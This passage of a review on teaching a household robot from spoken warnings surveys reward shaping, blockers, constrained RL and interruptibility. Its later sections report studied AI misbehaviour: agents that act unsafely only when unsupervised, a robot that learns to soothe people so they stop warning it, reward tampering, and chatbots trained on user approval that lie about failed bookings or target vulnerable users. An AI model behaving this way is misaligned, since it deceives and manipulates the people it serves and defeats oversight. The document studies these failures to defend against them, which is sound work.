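The sums cancel as before, but now leave −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The learned values therefore no longer rank the actions correctly by task reward, and the robot has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. If "forward" at the edge has a potential of −10, its learned value is 10 too high, and adding −10 corrects it.

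A person's remarks must still be turned into a potential. People say "good" or "stop", and few could score states or actions so that the scores cancel out properly. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which accepts any feedback and learns a potential from it. The method learns a second set of action values, using the feedback with its sign reversed as the reward. Those values serve as Φ, and the robot receives the differences between them as F. The method seemed to let a person give any feedback without changing the best policy.

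Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof by Harutyunyan and colleagues, who had argued that the leftover term was the potential's initial value, Φ₀(s, a), so starting every potential at zero would remove the need for a correction. The sum actually begins when the robot takes the action, and by then the potential has already changed, so the leftover term is the current value, Φₜ(s, a), which doesn't stay at zero.

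Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on a four-square grid. The learner earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a deliberately bad adviser gave it +1 for moving away from the goal. A method that protects the best policy should eventually overcome such advice. Over 50 runs, the learner using the 2015 method failed to settle on the best route, even with more exploration. A learner that added the current potential back before choosing an action found that route.

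The original method could speed up learning but was unsafe with bad advice. The corrected method was safe, but it was unexpectedly slower than learning with no advice, even when the adviser was good and rewarded moves towards the goal. The reversed sign makes the potential of a praised action negative, and more negative as praise builds up. The robot's learned values reflect the earlier, less negative potentials, so adding the latest one back subtracts too much and discourages the praised action.

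Behboudian and colleagues' own solution, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the advice only to bias the choice of action. The bias fades to zero before training ends. The method overcame bad advice on the small grid and sped up learning with good advice on harder tasks, but they chose a faster fade for bad advice than for good. With a household robot, the quality of the advice would not be known in advance. If the warning concerns a danger that the task reward leaves out, the robot will go back to the stairs once the bias has faded.

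Newer methods allow more kinds of extra reward but keep the same aim. In Generalized Reward Matching, which Bahrpeyma reviews, the extra reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as the program subtracts all of it before the run ends. If a warning took away 10 points for passing the edge, the program would return them later, while the robot was still carrying the laundry basket to its destination. ADOPS, a 2025 method, lets the total extra reward depend on the robot's actions. It uses the robot's value estimates to correct any extra reward that would make an action look better than one the task reward favours. In the example with two routes, the task reward favours the edge, so ADOPS would remove the warning's effect on the choice of route.

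### Using emotion to set the size

The Hamburg group wanted to use emotion to filter warnings, but a designer could also use it to scale the penalty. The following formula is an invented illustration:

F = −10 × p × (1 + 2a)

Here p is the estimated probability that the remark is a warning to the robot, and a is the speaker's estimated alarm, from 0 for calm to 1 for terrified. A calm "careful, the stairs" with p at 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a terrified "stop!" with the same p gives 27. A shout at the television with p at 0.1 and a at 1 gives 3.

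Without the 1 inside the brackets, the formula would multiply the penalty by a alone and give calm warnings no weight. In the example with two routes, calm warnings on half of the passes would produce an average penalty of 4.5 if the robot recognised all of them, which is barely enough to change its route. Terrified warnings at the same rate would produce an average penalty of 13.5.

It is doubtful that alarm should have this much influence. How alarmed people sound often depends on how late they noticed the danger, so a calm early warning would carry a smaller penalty than a last-second scream about the same staircase. Background noise could also inflate the penalty, because it made the Hamburg group's network rate speakers as more excited.

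The factor p reduces the harm from false alarms only if the recogniser gives real warnings higher values of p than other remarks. If it gives every shout a p of 0.3, the false penalties shrink to 30% of their size, but so do the real ones, and the robot is no better at telling the stairs from the television. The 2 in the formula at least limits the harm from any single error, because no remark, however loud, can bring a penalty of more than 30.

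## Using warnings to stop, restrict or advise the robot instead

A designer who cannot find a workable penalty can leave the reward unchanged and instead use warnings to halt the robot, train a separate program to block dangerous actions, help identify the best action, or bar the robot from part of the house.

### Stopping at once

The simplest use of "stop!" is as a switch outside the learner. When the recogniser detects the word, the wheels brake regardless of the action the policy has chosen. Zamani and colleagues wanted their robot to have a soft stop and an emergency stop, with as little delay as possible. A halt needs no credit assignment or reward value, because it applies to whatever the robot is doing now. A needless halt does little harm, so a designer could set the recogniser's threshold low for stopping and much higher for learning.

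The robot doesn't learn from being halted, so the switch protects it only while someone is watching. Stopping can also do more damage than finishing the movement, for example when the robot has one wheel over the top step or a pan of boiling water in its gripper.

### Learning which actions to block

A program can learn from a person's interruptions and keep blocking dangerous actions after the person has left. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this in three Atari games. For four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner was about to do something forbidden, the researcher substituted a safe action and the learner received a penalty. A neural network then learned to imitate these decisions and permanently took over the blocking, with the game running at full speed.

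The researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the learner's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, learners did these things more than 10,000 times in each game. With the blocker, the learner never did them in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

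Saunders and colleagues also trained learners that received the penalty without being blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward a learner could get in an episode, so breaking the rule was never worthwhile, but the learners never stopped breaking it. In Pong, the cause seems to be catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gradually overwrites what it learned about a danger it rarely meets. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off further learning and made the network always choose its most probable action, it stopped attempting the move. A penalty on the stairs could fail for the same reason, because a robot that avoids them successfully will have little recent experience of them.

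The blocker failed in a different way in Road Runner, where dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level and earn more points. An early blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in that data, and the retrained blocker let through about a twentieth as many deaths.

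The human labour is the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per frame × frames per forbidden action × forbidden actions needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of the forbidden move took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. If the learner had already been fairly safe and attempted the move only once in 100,000 frames, collecting them would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the estimate is at least a year. A cautious household robot has the same problem, since it makes few of the mistakes needed to train its blocker. The experiments also covered only dangers that a last-moment change of action can prevent, such as a robot being about to roll off a step, but not a robot already sliding.

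### Treating feedback as evidence

Advice can also influence the choice of action directly, as Krening's markers of +2000 and −2000 did in the Mario experiment. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed a version that takes account of mistakes in the feedback. They treat "right" and "wrong" as noisy evidence about whether an action is the best one. The probability that action a is best in state s, judging by its own labels alone, is

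P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Δ (delta) is the number of "right" labels for that action minus the number of "wrong" ones. C is the consistency of the feedback, the probability that a label is correct. Suppose someone has said "good" three times and "bad" once about turning left at the stairs. Then Δ is 2, and if C is 0.8, the probability that turning left is the correct action is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If a poor recogniser lowers C to 0.55, the same four remarks give 60%, and if C is 0.5 they have no effect.

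The robot combines this evidence with its own experience by multiplying the probabilities from the two sources and rescaling them. Suppose it can only go forward or turn left, and from experience it gives "forward" a 70% probability of being best. After one "bad" about going forward, with C at 0.8, it goes forward 37% of the time. After three, it still does so 3.5% of the time. This change is fast if the person is only expressing a preference, but slow if there is a staircase ahead.

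The advice takes effect at the robot's next choice, and the robot keeps its count of the labels. But if the task reward leaves out the danger, the robot's experience will eventually outweigh that count. For example, once the robot's own rewards put the probability that "forward" is best at 99.9%, three warnings lower it only to 94%.

Griffith and colleagues compared policy shaping with reward shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program in place of the human teacher. They measured how much more reward each learner gained than one without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. With perfect feedback after every action, policy shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and reward shaping gained 0.54. When only 55% of the feedback was correct, policy shaping did about as well as learning without a teacher (−0.01), while reward shaping did much worse (−0.47). Reward shaping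 was slightly ahead in one intermediate Pac-Man test, 0.17 against 0.13.

The penalties and bonuses also produced loops like the one that trapped the simulated cyclist. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep the reward for each label at 1 to avoid endless loops. But they had tuned reward shaping for perfect feedback and kept those settings for the harder tests, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Their simulated teacher also commented only on the action just performed, so the tests left out the problem of late reactions.

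### A separate limit on danger

In constrained reinforcement learning, the robot receives a cost for danger separately from its reward, and must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how many successful deliveries would offset a fall.

In the earlier example of two routes past the stairs, the short route earns 16 and the safe one 12. Suppose each pass along the edge has a cost of 1, and the average cost per trip must not exceed 0.1. The robot then does best by taking the short route on one trip in ten, for an average reward of 12.4. A common way to find such a policy is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. The weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. Here it would settle at 4, the difference between the two routes' rewards,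 without anyone having to calculate it. With a limit of zero, the robot would always take the safe route.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) learn the cost from feedback. Between rounds of training, a person or a program labels each segment of the learner's recorded behaviour as unsafe if any part of it was unsafe, and as safe otherwise. Each state is given the label of its segment, and a neural network learns to predict these labels. In effect, a state has a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

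This is another answer to credit assignment, and it tends to err by being too cautious. If six out of ten segments that include a harmless hallway also include the stairs, the method treats the hallway as dangerous until shorter segments or more recordings separate the two. With enough correct labels, it does not treat dangerous states as safe, so a policy that respects the learned limit also respects the true one. To save the evaluator's time, the program requests labels only for recordings that contain enough unfamiliar states. Chirra and colleagues report that, on standard simulated safety tasks and in simulated driving, the method performed about as well as learners that knew the true cost.

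The method is slow to act because the labels arrive after the behaviour is over. The limit also applies to an average, so any limit above zero allows occasional violations, and a robot that is still learning can exceed it. The evaluator gives explicit "safe" labels, but a shout in the living room would provide only "unsafe" ones, so a household robot would have to guess from silence what was safe.

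### Closing off space by voice

The Hamburg group's puzzle experiment restricted the robot without reward learning. Zamani, Beik Mohammadi and colleagues presented it at a workshop in May 2018 as *Learning Spatial Representation for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration in Joint Manual Tasks*. A person at a table assembled a tangram, a puzzle of seven flat shapes, while a robot arm used an electromagnet to fetch pieces from the far side. The person drew an outline on the table with a finger and said what it meant, for example "please do not enter this area". A ceiling camera tracked the fingertip.

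The program gives each area a value from 0 (free) to 1 (forbidden). It adds the restricted areas, and the person's own arm, to a simulated copy of the table as solid obstacles. An ordinary motion planner then finds a path around them. The instruction therefore takes effect as soon as the arm plans its next movement, and it applies to every task on that table.

Some areas are only partly restricted, so the arm may pass over the printed picture of the finished puzzle but must not drop anything on it. If no path satisfies every instruction, the design relaxes the weakly worded ones first, such as "If possible try to stay away from the pattern" before "Absolutely do not touch my new smartphone". This is more sensible than using emphasis to increase a penalty, because the strength of the wording matters only when the instructions conflict.

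The design also covers warnings given during the task. If someone says "Not there!" without pointing, the program adds the arm's current position to the map. This is the closest the group came to the example of a warning shouted at a staircase. One warning would be enough, but a late one would mark the wrong spot. The map also would not help with a different staircase, because it records only the location, not what makes it dangerous. Zamani and colleagues describe initial trials but give no success rates.

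### Taking over the controls

Several recent projects train real robots from takeovers, in which a person takes the controls and steers. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot without any task reward. The two tasks were to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front, and to follow a person at a distance. Training took no more than 15 minutes.

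Five times a second, the program records the action the robot proposed and, during a takeover, the action the person chose instead. It trains the robot's value estimates towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action the person overrode. It passes these values back to earlier steps using the Q-learning rule, with the reward set to zero throughout. It also trains the policy to imitate the person. Takeovers are rare, but the program draws half its training examples from them.

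A shout would supply only the −1, but the +1 has a drawback near a staircase. If the person steers the robot away at the edge, the best action there gains a high value, and the Q-learning rule passes that value back to the actions that led to the edge. The robot learns to turn at the edge, but this rule gives it no reason to keep its distance.

Peng and colleagues assume that the person's action is the best one, which is optimistic. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Depending on the person, the human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. RLIF, a method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes, avoids Peng and colleagues' assumption by giving the robot a negative reward at the moment a person takes over. This suits a shouted warning well, since RLIF needs only the person's objection, but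 it brings back the reward penalty and its problems.

Takeovers also require attention and judgement. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers significantly affected learning on real robots, and that letting the robot explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent guidance. The researchers wrote a procedure for the operator, which began with the operator completing the first three to five attempts for the robot, but they found it impractical to follow strictly, and a startled person at home is even less likely to follow one.

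*UniIntervene* (2026) gives some of this work to a program that detects when a robot has stopped making progress and helps it recover. On five tasks with a real robot arm, average success was 8.6% higher than with HiL-SERL, a method that learns from human takeovers, and people intervened 57% less often. But if a robot were driving quickly towards the stairs, its own estimate would still show good progress, so a person would still need to shout a warning.

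### When an interruption teaches the wrong lesson

Stopping a robot can unintentionally change what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even when it is dry.

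Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. Pressing the button makes the robot follow a fixed rule, such as backing away. A learner is safely interruptible if it still ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, because its update uses the best next action even when an interruption forces a different one, whereas SARSA's update uses the forced action. Suppose the best action at the edge has a value of 6 and the forced retreat has a value of 1. With γ at 0.9 and a step reward of zero, Q-learning always moves its estimate for approaching the edge towards 5.4. SARSA moves its estimate towards 0.9 whenever someone interrupts, so frequent interruptions lower it. To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong replace the forced action in SARSA's update with one the robot's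 own policy would have chosen.

The proof for Q-learning has strict conditions. It applies to a table of values with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the robot must keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions that always succeeded could prevent this, so the robot has to ignore some button presses, though fewer as time goes on. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, it ignores 10% of presses in a state it has visited 100 times, which would be unacceptable at the top of a staircase. The guarantee also requires the interruption to act through the robot's own actions. If someone picks up the robot and carries it away, the same action leads to a different state, and the robot will learn from that too. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the guarantee extends to methods that adjust the policy directly.

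They also assume that the designer has written the correct reward, in which case the robot has nothing to learn from being stopped. The laundry robot's reward leaves out the stairs, so the robot has to learn about them in another way, such as through a penalty, a cost or a closed area.

### A staircase and a television

For a rare and severe hazard, a reward penalty is weak protection on its own. The robot has to approach the edge of the staircase to receive the penalty, may forget it later, and will still go ahead whenever the reward for the delivery outweighs it. Halting the robot and then closing the area on its map works from the first warning and does not depend on the robot's learned values. The owner can also see and delete a mistake on the map, such as a hallway closed because the recogniser picked up a shout on television. Finding and undoing a mistaken change in a neural network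 is much harder. Protecting the robot at other staircases would require a blocker or a learned cost, both of which need examples. Collecting 120 examples, the number that sufficed in Pong, would take more than two years at one dangerous approach a week, so a designer would have to gather most of them in simulation.

Suppose instead that someone has a mild preference that the robot not pass between her and the television. With a penalty of 3 per pass and 1 per step, the robot goes behind the sofa when that adds one or two steps and crosses in front when the detour is longer, which is probably what she wants. A blocker would leave the robot stuck if a chair obstructed the route behind the sofa. Policy shaping would usually keep the robot from crossing in front, and an occasional lapse would do no harm, but a "wrong" label doesn't show how long a detour she would accept.

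## Learning to avoid the warning or to influence the person

A designer may penalise the robot for each warning to keep it away from the stairs. But the penalty applies only if someone notices the danger and speaks, and the recogniser detects the warning. The robot can therefore reduce its penalties either by avoiding the stairs or by making warnings less frequent while still going near the edge.

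In the earlier example, the short route past the edge earns 16 and the safe route earns 12. With a penalty of 10 and a recogniser that detects 82.5% of warnings, the safe route earns more on average only if the person warns the robot more than about 48% of the times it passes the edge.

The share of passes that draw a warning can fall even if the robot does nothing to reduce it. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023), a guide to machines that recognise emotion, notes that people sometimes ignore a robot's mistakes and may give less feedback over time. If an owner warned the robot on 60% of its passes in the first week and 40% in the third, the robot would return to the edge, although the stairs are as dangerous as before.

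### When the robot can tell that it is alone

Suppose the owner warns the robot on every pass she sees but is home for only half of them. If the robot cannot detect her, it learns one value for each route, whereas with a sensor that detects people it learns separate values for when she is home and when she is out.

| What the robot can sense | Short route | Safe route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
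| Nothing about the owner | 11.9 | 12 | Safe |
| Owner at home | 7.75 | 12 | Safe |
| Owner out | 16 | 12 | Edge |

The sensor makes the robot less safe. A larger penalty would not help, because the robot never receives it in an empty house. The owner would see the robot take the safe route every time and wrongly assume that it had learned about the stairs.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent on a grid gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the runs, and the agent can observe whether it is there. The researchers wanted the agent to avoid the tile in every run, so they also kept a hidden score that subtracted 30 for crossing it, with or without the supervisor.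 *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same test and reports that taking the shortcut unsupervised gives a visible reward of 47 but a hidden score of 17.

Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. The researchers compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They add that nobody had designed these algorithms to handle the problem, so the failure is to be expected from a learner that simply maximises its reward.

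One remedy is to keep applying the penalty when nobody is there. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that when a human supervisor leaves, the robot stops observing the reward, but the task stays the same and she would still give the same rewards if she were present. Silence in an empty house is therefore missing data, and a program is wrong to record it as a penalty of zero. With a stored prediction like TAMER's, the short route would earn 6 whether or not the owner is home.

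Some experimental results support this. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) reports that a learned reward model let agents apply what they had learned in monitored states to unmonitored ones. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learned from 50 queries on a supervised grid much like the one above. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the agent kept to the best route in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four.

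The method in *Parenting* works only if nothing else important about the surroundings changes when the supervisor is absent. In a real house, the rooms may be dark and the doors closed when the owner is out, and a predictor trained on bright images may not work there. The predictor could also learn that the edge is bad only when somebody is nearby, because every warning in its training data was given with somebody nearby. A designer could prevent this by withholding information about people from the predictor, but some hazards do depend on people, as when driving fast through a kitchen may be harmless unless a toddler is there.

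Leike and colleagues also suggest random inspections. Suppose someone reviews recordings of a random share of the unwatched trips and enters a penalty of 40 for each pass along the edge. The average penalty per pass exceeds 4 if she reviews more than one trip in ten. The penalty arrives hours late, so the program has to attach it to the recorded step. Inspections also work only if the robot cannot tell from its sensors which trips she will review.

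### A soothing sound

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot can play a soothing sound as it drives. The sound costs 1 point and lowers the chance of a warning from 50% to 10% of passes. With the same recogniser and a penalty of 10, the short route with the sound earns

16 − 1 − 0.1 × 0.825 × 10 ≈ 14.2

Without the soothing sound, the robot earns 11.9 on the short route, slightly less than the 12 it earns on the safe route. When it can play the sound, it soothes the person and takes the short route past the stairs on every trip.

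This result depends on several assumptions. The task reward must leave out the danger, since otherwise falls would lower the value of the short route. The sound must make people object less, though it might instead make them look up. The robot must make the sound near the stairs often enough to learn its effect, and must connect it to the absence of a warning a few seconds later. Finally, the program must treat a missing warning as a penalty of zero.

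The robot in the example doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, because Q-learning raises the value of actions that are followed by more reward. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions for short-term reward, at the expense of their long-term well-being. The paper argues that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

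Raising the penalty above about 36 would make the safe route best again if there were no false alarms. But no penalty works in the earlier example, where every step has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The safe route is longer, so it collects more false penalties, which raises the minimum penalty needed to 1,200. Any penalty above 75 already keeps the robot in its charger.

The designer could instead raise the penalty for the sound above about 3.2 points, but only if she had foreseen the trick. The robot might find other tricks, such as passing the stairs while the washing machine was running. If the noise cut the share of warnings recognised from 82.5% to 40%, the short route would earn 14 points without the robot soothing anyone.

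A seemingly more general solution, barring any reward for a change in a person's mood, would not reduce what the laundry robot gains from the soothing sound. The robot never received any reward for calm and gained from it only because calm people gave fewer warnings. Scaling the penalty by the speaker's alarm, as in the earlier formula, would increase the gain, because calming a terrified speaker cuts the penalty for the same words from 27 to 9. The bar would rule out tutoring robots that earn reward for a happier face, and perhaps the robot that Akalin and Loutfi describe, which received reward for actions that moved its user into a desirable state, such as having completed an activity.

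A better design uses the warning as evidence about the stairs. The program estimates how dangerous the edge is and applies that estimate as a penalty every time the robot passes, whether or not anyone complains. With an estimate of −10, the short route gives a total reward of 6, and playing the sound lowers this to 5, so the robot gains nothing by soothing the owner.

The estimate still has to come from what people say. If the predictor receives the sound as an input, it will learn that passes with the sound draw few warnings and treat the stairs as safer when the sound plays. If it ignores the sound but counts each pass without a warning as evidence of safety, the estimate will slowly fall because the soothed owner gives fewer warnings. So the designer has to build in the knowledge that the sound affects the person, not the stairs. She would need to do the same for the washing machine and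 anything else that affects whether people speak up.

### Rewards that the learner can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a general theory of this problem. In its model, the reward depends on the robot's situation, its action, and θ (theta), the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The robot's actions can change θ, so the same action can have different values depending on which version of the person judges it, and the designer has to choose that version.

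An obvious choice is to let the person judge each moment as she is at that moment:

total = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues class TAMER as close to this objective. In their example of what can go wrong, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later showing at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the best policy is to convert him, even though he objected at the start. They also prove that, in a simple class of problems with two possible cognitive states, changing the person becomes the best policy over a long enough period whenever the changed person's average reward is higher.

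The staircase has the same structure. Suppose an alert owner rates a pass along the edge at −20 and a soothed owner rates it at 0, while the sound still costs 1. The designer's choice of judge then decides the route:

| Whose judgement counts | Edge with sound | Edge without sound | Safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner as she is at the time | 15 | −4 | 12 |
| The alert owner, always | −5 | −4 | 12 |
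| The soothed owner, always | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Freezing the reward based on the owner's judgement when she is alert solves the problem here. But if the program learned her preferences while she was soothed, freezing them would send the robot along the edge permanently, whatever she said later. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They add that periodically retraining the reward may not undo it, because a person the system keeps in the influenced state may express the same preference again.

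If the recogniser keeps training on recordings from the home, the robot's behaviour can gradually change what the recogniser labels as a warning. For example, an owner who has grown used to seeing the robot near an edge may mutter "careful" so often that the recogniser starts treating the word as ordinary speech. Freezing the recogniser prevents this drift but also preserves its existing mistakes, including any with a new resident's voice.

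A frozen recogniser can still receive bad input. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, tomato plants dry out and the agent earns reward for each one that looks watered. The agent can also step into a bucket, which makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. A robot that learned to pass the stairs when the washing machine was loud enough to drown out a warning would be corrupting its microphone's input in much the same way.

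Making the robot more short-sighted only partly solves the problem. Setting γ to zero would remove any reason to play the sound early, but it would also bring back the problem of ignored deliveries. Some influence is also rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that gives more weight to future rewards has more reason to avoid it.

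They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks rewarding influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This works well on the staircase. It rules out the edge, which the alert owner rates below zero, and allows the safe route, which both versions of her rate at 12. But suppose she sometimes has a migraine, during which she rates any delivery at −30. The safe route then fails the test too, and the robot has to stay in its charger even on days when she has no migraine.

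### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Experiments on chatbots give some idea of how readily a learner finds such tricks, but they are only indirect evidence about robots. A chatbot influences people mainly through language and can train on thousands of conversations, while a household robot has fewer ways to influence people and sees far fewer reactions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from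 the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. A designer who removed the soothing sound could likewise end up with a robot that waits for the washing machine.

In another setting, users told a chatbot about a harmful habit, such as drug use, and some approved of it only when it encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habit, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This resembles the robot that behaves well only when its owner is at home.

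Language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. They acknowledge that one setting is unrealistic, but argue that the simulated reactions need to be realistic for only a small minority, since the chatbot learned to target 2% of users. Training over longer conversations was unstable and did not make the harm noticeably worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks, which a household robot would have time for.

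Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report evidence from real people in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. At Meta, they trained a program to predict which of a chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them. The share of its replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye on every turn. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so in the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one.

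The same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness. A milder version gained 9.7% more hearts and scored only 4% lower on helpfulness. The predictor also tended to give refusals low scores, even when refusing was right, because people seldom reward a refusal. A robot could likewise be penalised for refusing to carry a child downstairs if the family reacted with disappointment. Saying goodbye too often is far less serious than the behaviour that emerged with simulated users, but it occurred with real users and with a signal that Han and colleagues had chosen because it correlated with people coming back.

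These experiments are a good reason to test a robot when it appears to be unobserved. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal the harmful chatbots, especially those that targeted 2% of users. In some cases, more safety training improved the test scores without making the chatbot much safer. A robot that takes the edge whenever the house is empty would be easy to catch with a log of its routes. But if it misbehaved in only 2% of situations, a tester would need 149 randomly chosen trips for a 95% chance of catching it. She would also need to test it around people in different moods, because tests in an empty house would never reveal the soothing sound.

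### Robots that influence people

Human feedback has led at least one robot to mislead the people judging it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. Like the soothing robot, this one earned approval without doing what its evaluators wanted, though it changed what they saw rather than their mood.

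A simulation in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) comes closer to influencing a person's attitude. A robot searches 15 sites ahead of a human teammate and advises at each one whether to put on heavy protective gear. Bad advice lowers the teammate's trust more than good advice raises it. The robot's reward depends only on the teammate's injuries and the time taken.

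Guo and colleagues first assumed that a distrustful teammate tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under this assumption, the robot's best plan was to recommend the opposite of what it wanted a distrustful teammate to do, and to push a neutral teammate towards distrust. In runs with accurate sensing and a starting trust of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, trust fell to 0.22 on average. Adding a reward for gaining trust raised final trust to 0.35, but the average mission score worsened from −768 to −833. The trust reward also stopped the manipulation in most situations, though not near the end of the mission, when little time remained to benefit from trust.

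When the robot's model assumed instead that a distrustful teammate would ignore the advice and decide alone, the robot did not manipulate anyone. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how people behave. No real people took part, and the robot calculated its plan from a formula for trust, whereas the laundry robot would have to learn from experience what changes people's behaviour. The remedy is still interesting because it rewards the robot for changing a person's attitude, which a strict bar on such rewards would forbid.

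Other researchers design robots to influence people on purpose. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) calls a robot's policy influential if it earns more reward than the robot's initial policy and the person behaves differently in response. The soothing robot fits this definition, but so does the paper's example of a self-driving car that merges in front of an aggressive driver to make him drive more defensively. In a user study in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), robots that counted on people's trust communicated more through their actions and involved people more. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal what they want. A household robot could put this idea to good use by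 slowing down where its owner can see it and giving her time to object.

### False warnings and who may give them

People can also manipulate the robot. A child may shout "stop!" to see it brake, or a resident who dislikes it may scold it until it stays out of the living room. Williams and colleagues list deliberately harmful feedback among the risks of training on users' reactions. Han and colleagues report that some of their users' feedback was adversarial, and that they left it in the training data and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage.

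How much harm a prankster can do depends on how much better the safe route scores than the edge. With a penalty of 10 and warnings on half of the passes along the edge, the safe route is only about 0.1 points better, so false warnings on one in 60 trips along it would send the robot back to the edge. With a penalty of 40, the prankster would have to give false warnings on more than a third of those trips, and the robot would then retreat to its charger, which is at least a safe failure.

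The program could estimate each person's reliability separately, using the consistency C from policy shaping. But if a child's "wrong" has been false 80% of the time, C is 0.2, and the formula treats the child's next "wrong" as evidence that the action is 80% likely to be right. A single truthful warning about the stairs would then encourage the robot to go ahead. To prevent this, the designer should keep C at or above 0.5, the value at which a remark has no effect on learning.

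In another of their tests, Leike and colleagues had an opponent predict which of two boxes an agent would open and hide the reward in the other one. The agent's best defence was to choose at random, but acting at random would be dangerous for a robot at the top of a staircase. Comparing independent sources is more promising. Leike and colleagues describe work by Everitt and colleagues in which an agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, and so detect and discard corrupted observations. A household program could similarly compare a warning with other people's warnings and with the robot's own depth camera. However, the most valuable warning is often about something that only one person has noticed, and this check would rate that warning as the least reliable.

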